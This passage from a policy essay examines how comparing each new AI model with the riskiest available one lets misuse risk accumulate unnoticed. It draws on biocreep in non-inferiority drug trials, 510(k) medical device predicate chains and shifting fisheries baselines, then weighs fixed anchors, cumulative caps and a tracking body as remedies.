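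The second recommendation is more transparency about the factors behind the risk, which could let outsiders redo the comparison with another baseline. The third is that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This is the hardest, because someone has to keep estimating the combined risk to know when that point is near. Developers also can't withdraw published weights, so they would have to reduce much of the risk in other ways.

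The Frontier Model Forum sets out the choice from the industry's side. A static standard, fixed at a date such as 2023, is consistent and easy to check, but the Forum has three objections to it:

- It could hold a developer back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.
- A developer might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards.
- The threats themselves change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

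The Forum finds that marginal assessments adapt to such changes but allow risk creep, where risk accumulates gradually, and let one irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everybody. This admission is somewhat more credible because the Forum's members are the companies that benefit most from a moving baseline.

Its first two objections are good reasons not to expect a company to obey a fixed limit on its own, but a company can still publish a comparison with 2023. The third objection applies to that comparison too. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raises the success rate without AI from 2% to 4%. A comparison with 2023 would wrongly include those two percentage points in AI's effect. Researchers can correct for this by also estimating what people could do today without AI.

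The Forum suggests developers might commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current baseline across the industry, and share enough about their safeguards to make this possible. That would keep any member from being the first to lower the standard. But if a careless outsider lowered it, members could lower their own standards to match without breaking the commitment.

Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow version of the decline. In the fast one, a single company drops its safeguards and several rivals quickly do the same. In the slow one, which they compare to a frog in gradually heated water, companies make many small concessions and nobody notices the total. The slow version is less likely to provoke an immediate public backlash. The law might restrain companies somewhat, because a company that weakens its own protection against a risk will struggle to argue that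 it couldn't have foreseen the harm. This restraint is weaker when the risk comes from a more capable model with unchanged safeguards.

### Drugs that are "not much worse" than the last one

Medical researchers have worried about a similar drift for more than twenty years. Once an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo instead may be unethical, so companies often test a new drug against the old one. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a preset limit, called the margin.

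If the new drug becomes the comparator for the next one, and each drug is a little worse than the last, patients may end up with one that barely works. Researchers call this "biocreep".

Regulators try to prevent it through the choice of margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) explains that US and European guidance uses two limits. The first preserves part of the comparator's effect, typically at least half. The second is the loss that is clinically acceptable given the new drug's other advantages. The company should use the narrower of the two.

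The first limit depends on which drug's effect the company has to preserve. Suppose 30% of patients improve on placebo and 50% on drug A, so A's effect is 20 percentage points. Preserving half of that effect gives a margin of 10 points. The table shows the lowest true improvement rate each later drug could have under different rules.

| Drug | Ten-point margin every time | Half the previous drug's effect | Half of drug A's effect |
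|---|---|---|---|
| B, tested against A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C, tested against B | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| D, tested against C | 20% | 32.5% | 40% |

If the margin is ten points each time, C may work no better than placebo, and D may work worse. Recalculating the margin from each new comparator slows the decline, but the effect still shrinks towards zero. Only the last rule stops the decline, because if B has already used up the whole allowance, C must be at least as good as B.

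*A victim of its own progress*, an article on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator. Those trials may be old, and patients and their other treatments may have changed since then. An AI developer would have the same difficulty reconstructing what people could do in 2023.

The table shows the worst case. A drug passes only if the whole 95% interval for the difference falls within the margin, so a drug that is truly ten points worse would pass about 2.5% of the time. This standard is stricter than "no significant difference", which a small, imprecise trial can easily produce. The laboratory trial of beginners found no significant uplift, but its interval extended to a gain of 6.9 percentage points, so it would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points.

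Even the stricter standard wrongly accepts inferior drugs more often when participants don't keep to their assigned treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of this error can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the groups' results more alike, which hides the drug's inferiority, just as a control group's secret use of AI hides uplift.

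The margins are sometimes wide. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found many trials in which the new treatment had no clear advantage to make up for a possible loss of effect. These included comparisons of stents and heart valves from different makers, often with relative margins above 1.5, which allow the rate of bad outcomes to be more than 50% higher. If each new stent were compared with the previous one, a margin of 1.5 would allow a 4% complication rate to rise to 6%, then 9%, then 13.5%.

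### How often biocreep happens

Nobody has a good count of how often accepted treatments gradually become less effective over successive trials. Gladstone and Vach examined the margins of 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated how well each trial would screen out less effective treatments. In their middle scenario, the median trial had a 56% chance that a treatment it accepted was less effective than the standard one. They concluded that most trials gave too little protection against a gradual decline.

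That 56% comes from a model, and it depends heavily on how good the treatments are when they enter the trials.

| Scenario | Less effective treatments entering the trials (assumed) | Less effective treatments among those accepted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 36% |
| Middle | 69% | 52% |
| Pessimistic | 84% | 68% |

In all three scenarios, the trials remove some of the worse treatments. Under the optimistic assumption, most of the accepted treatments are at least as good as the old ones. "Less effective" also includes treatments that are only trivially worse. The study estimated the chance of accepting a less effective treatment at a single step, but didn't follow successive drugs over time. It shows that biocreep could easily happen under current margins, but not how much effectiveness any real group of drugs has lost.

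The baseline may drift more steadily for AI models than for drugs. A new drug can be better or worse than its predecessor, and a good one raises the standard for the next. The AI baseline follows the riskiest model available, so a safer model doesn't lower it while the riskier one remains, and nobody can withdraw the riskier one if its weights are open.

### Medical devices approved by comparison with older ones

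The chain is better documented for medical devices. In the US, a company can often sell a new device without a clinical trial through a route called 510(k), by persuading the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and so may its own predicate, back to devices sold before a 1976 law.

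Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain, for DePuy's ASR XL implant, in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013). High-risk devices are supposed to go through a stricter process that requires clinical data, but a temporary exception from 1976 still covered metal-on-metal hips. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to set a schedule for ending the exception, but in December 2012 the exception still applied to 19 types of device.

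The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain part of what went wrong with the ASR XL. The implant's maker could compare three of its characteristics with different predicates, even though no predicate had all three.

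AI comparisons can fail in the same way. Using the highest open-weight score on each test as the baseline makes sense when an attacker can switch between models. But a new model might match one open-weight model at biology and another at working through long tasks on its own. None of its scores would exceed the baseline, yet having both abilities in one model could let someone do things that were impractical before. Testers would need to test whole tasks as well as separate skills.

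The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) generally isn't designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no adjustment could change this as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. Nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices at the start of the chains. Even among devices with new technological features, the FDA found 99.5% equivalent in fiscal years 2005 to 2007. The report recommended replacing 510(k) with a process that checks devices before and after they go on sale.

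The same committee saw no public-health crisis and did not suggest that many cleared devices were dangerous. It thought years of use gave at least some confidence in the older devices, but complained that the available data were too poor to tell whether cleared devices were safe. The FDA and the industry disagreed with its call to abandon the process, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011). The process remains in use, and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons says about 98% of orthopaedic devices enter the market this way, without supporting clinical data.

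Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* studied 77 meshes that the FDA had cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had one cited predicate but 33 devices in its full ancestry, spread over about seven generations. A long ancestry isn't in itself evidence of harm, since each generation may have been an improvement.

Recall records are more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at 156 devices that had received the FDA's most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. MedTech Dive reports that 56 of them had a predicate with the same kind of recall, and the study found that nearly half of the 156 later became predicates themselves. In another study that MedTech Dive covered, companies that cited older predicates were less likely to have their products recalled, possibly because an old device has had time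 to show its faults. An AI model released last month has not had that time, even if it is the right comparator for estimating what the next release will change.

### Forgetting where the baseline began

For the device chains, records of the earlier devices at least existed. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how researchers in his field could lose track of the starting point altogether, because each generation compared fish stocks only with those at the start of its own career. Pauly wanted scientists to use older accounts, including anecdotes such as one about a fisherman in the 1920s annoyed by all the bluefin tuna tangled in his mackerel nets.

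AI researchers could make the same mistake in a few years. Someone who started work in 2026 may regard that year's models as normal. Unlike the fisheries scientists, they can keep the old models and test results.

### A fixed anchor beside the current comparison

The easiest remedy is to publish two comparisons. At the tenth release in the example, the developer would report that its model adds one percentage point over the best available model and that the success rate is now ten points above the starting level. Any developer could do this alone, but an outside body should choose the starting year so that each company doesn't pick the one that suits it.

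Adding a comparison with the old model costs little for tests that run on a computer, as long as somebody has kept that model. A trial with people would need a third group, or well-preserved data from an earlier trial's control group. The laboratory trial of beginners cost $1.9 million with two groups, so few developers would pay for a third at every release.

The tests also become useless for comparing new models once they all get full marks. Testers have to plan ahead and introduce harder tasks before then, running some of the same models on both the old and new sets to connect the two scales.

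Because an anchor doesn't stop a release, it avoids the Frontier Model Forum's objection that a fixed standard would hold careful developers back, but it also can't prevent drift by itself.

### A cap on the cumulative total

A cap would prevent this accumulation, at least in theory. A developer couldn't get around the cap by splitting a release into smaller steps. With half-point steps, the first release to exceed the cap would be the eleventh instead of the sixth, but the success rate would still stop at 7%.

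*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits that state directly how much risk is too much. One example is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This works as a cumulative cap only if everyone measures the rise from the same fixed level. If each developer measures it from the latest model, the rule limits only the risk added by each release.

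A single company could adopt a cap, but its rivals could use up the allowance. So a government, or preferably several together, would have to operate it and decide who gets what remains of the allowance. In the example, the sixth developer adds no more risk than each of the first five but is the only one refused. Developers who expected this would hurry to release first. A government could instead let the sixth developer release its model if it reduced the risk elsewhere, for instance by paying for defences that lower the success rate by a point.

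The cap would also deprive the public of the benefits of the models it blocks, and it would block some of them by mistake because of measurement errors. If the estimated success rate can be wrong by two percentage points in either direction, a regulator applying the 7% limit might block the fourth release or allow the seventh.

Foreign open-weight models are a harder problem. If one raises the success rate to 9%, a country with a 7% limit is over it. Blocking a domestic model that would on its own raise the rate to 8% may do little to prevent misuse, but allowing it would make the limit meaningless. The country would do better to treat 7% as the point at which it must strengthen its defences, whichever developer's model caused the excess.

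### Re-estimating absolute risk

Adding up the increases in risk that developers report can't replace an estimate of the total risk, because each report has errors and none covers changes outside AI. Researchers could periodically re-estimate the total.

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds the effect of AI to a no-AI baseline, which would suit tracking accumulated risk. Loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline because the danger comes from the AI itself, so the risk that AI adds is the total risk.

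An annual update would also need to account for how much criminals use AI. Murray and colleagues estimate the added risk by assuming that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. This gives a helpful upper estimate, but an update that kept the assumption would miss growth in the number of users.

Research groups such as SaferAI could do this work, and a government institute could commission it. Most of the cost is expert time, and estimates for rare catastrophes will still span a wide range. The experts may also come to judge each year's models against what they have become used to, in which case their estimates will look stable while the risk rises. Giving them the same written description of the baseline every time would help.

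An annual estimate might also come too late. With ten releases a year, the success rate could rise from 2% to 12% before the estimate arrived. A running total of the increases developers report could trigger an earlier review, for example when it reached three percentage points.

### A body that tracks the total

Williams and colleagues think gradual decline is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. Monitoring it is a job for a government more than for any one developer, as with cumulative effects in environmental review.

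A bank can look sound by itself while the financial system becomes fragile, so "macroprudential" regulators monitor the whole system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar early-warning system for AI. It concedes that the estimates would be imperfect, like the risk weights that the international Basel rules use to determine how much capital banks must hold. It says much of the value comes from requiring someone to make and document an estimate, linking it to specific controls and having outsiders review it regularly.

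Banks have gamed their risk figures, and AI developers would have similar reasons to do so. The proposal would counter this by using standard tables of risk factors and giving third parties the right to audit. Auditing a bank is still easier, because its loans are on its books and there is no comparable record of what criminals do with open-weight models.

The American and British AI institutes, CAISI and AISI, could take on part of the job because they already test models from several developers. They would need steady funding, staff who can run the tests, and confidential information about safeguards, which they couldn't get for a foreign hosted model unless its developer cooperated. A tracking body could begin by publishing an estimate of the total, with its margin of error, without new legal powers, but it would need the power to refuse a release before it could stop the sixth one.
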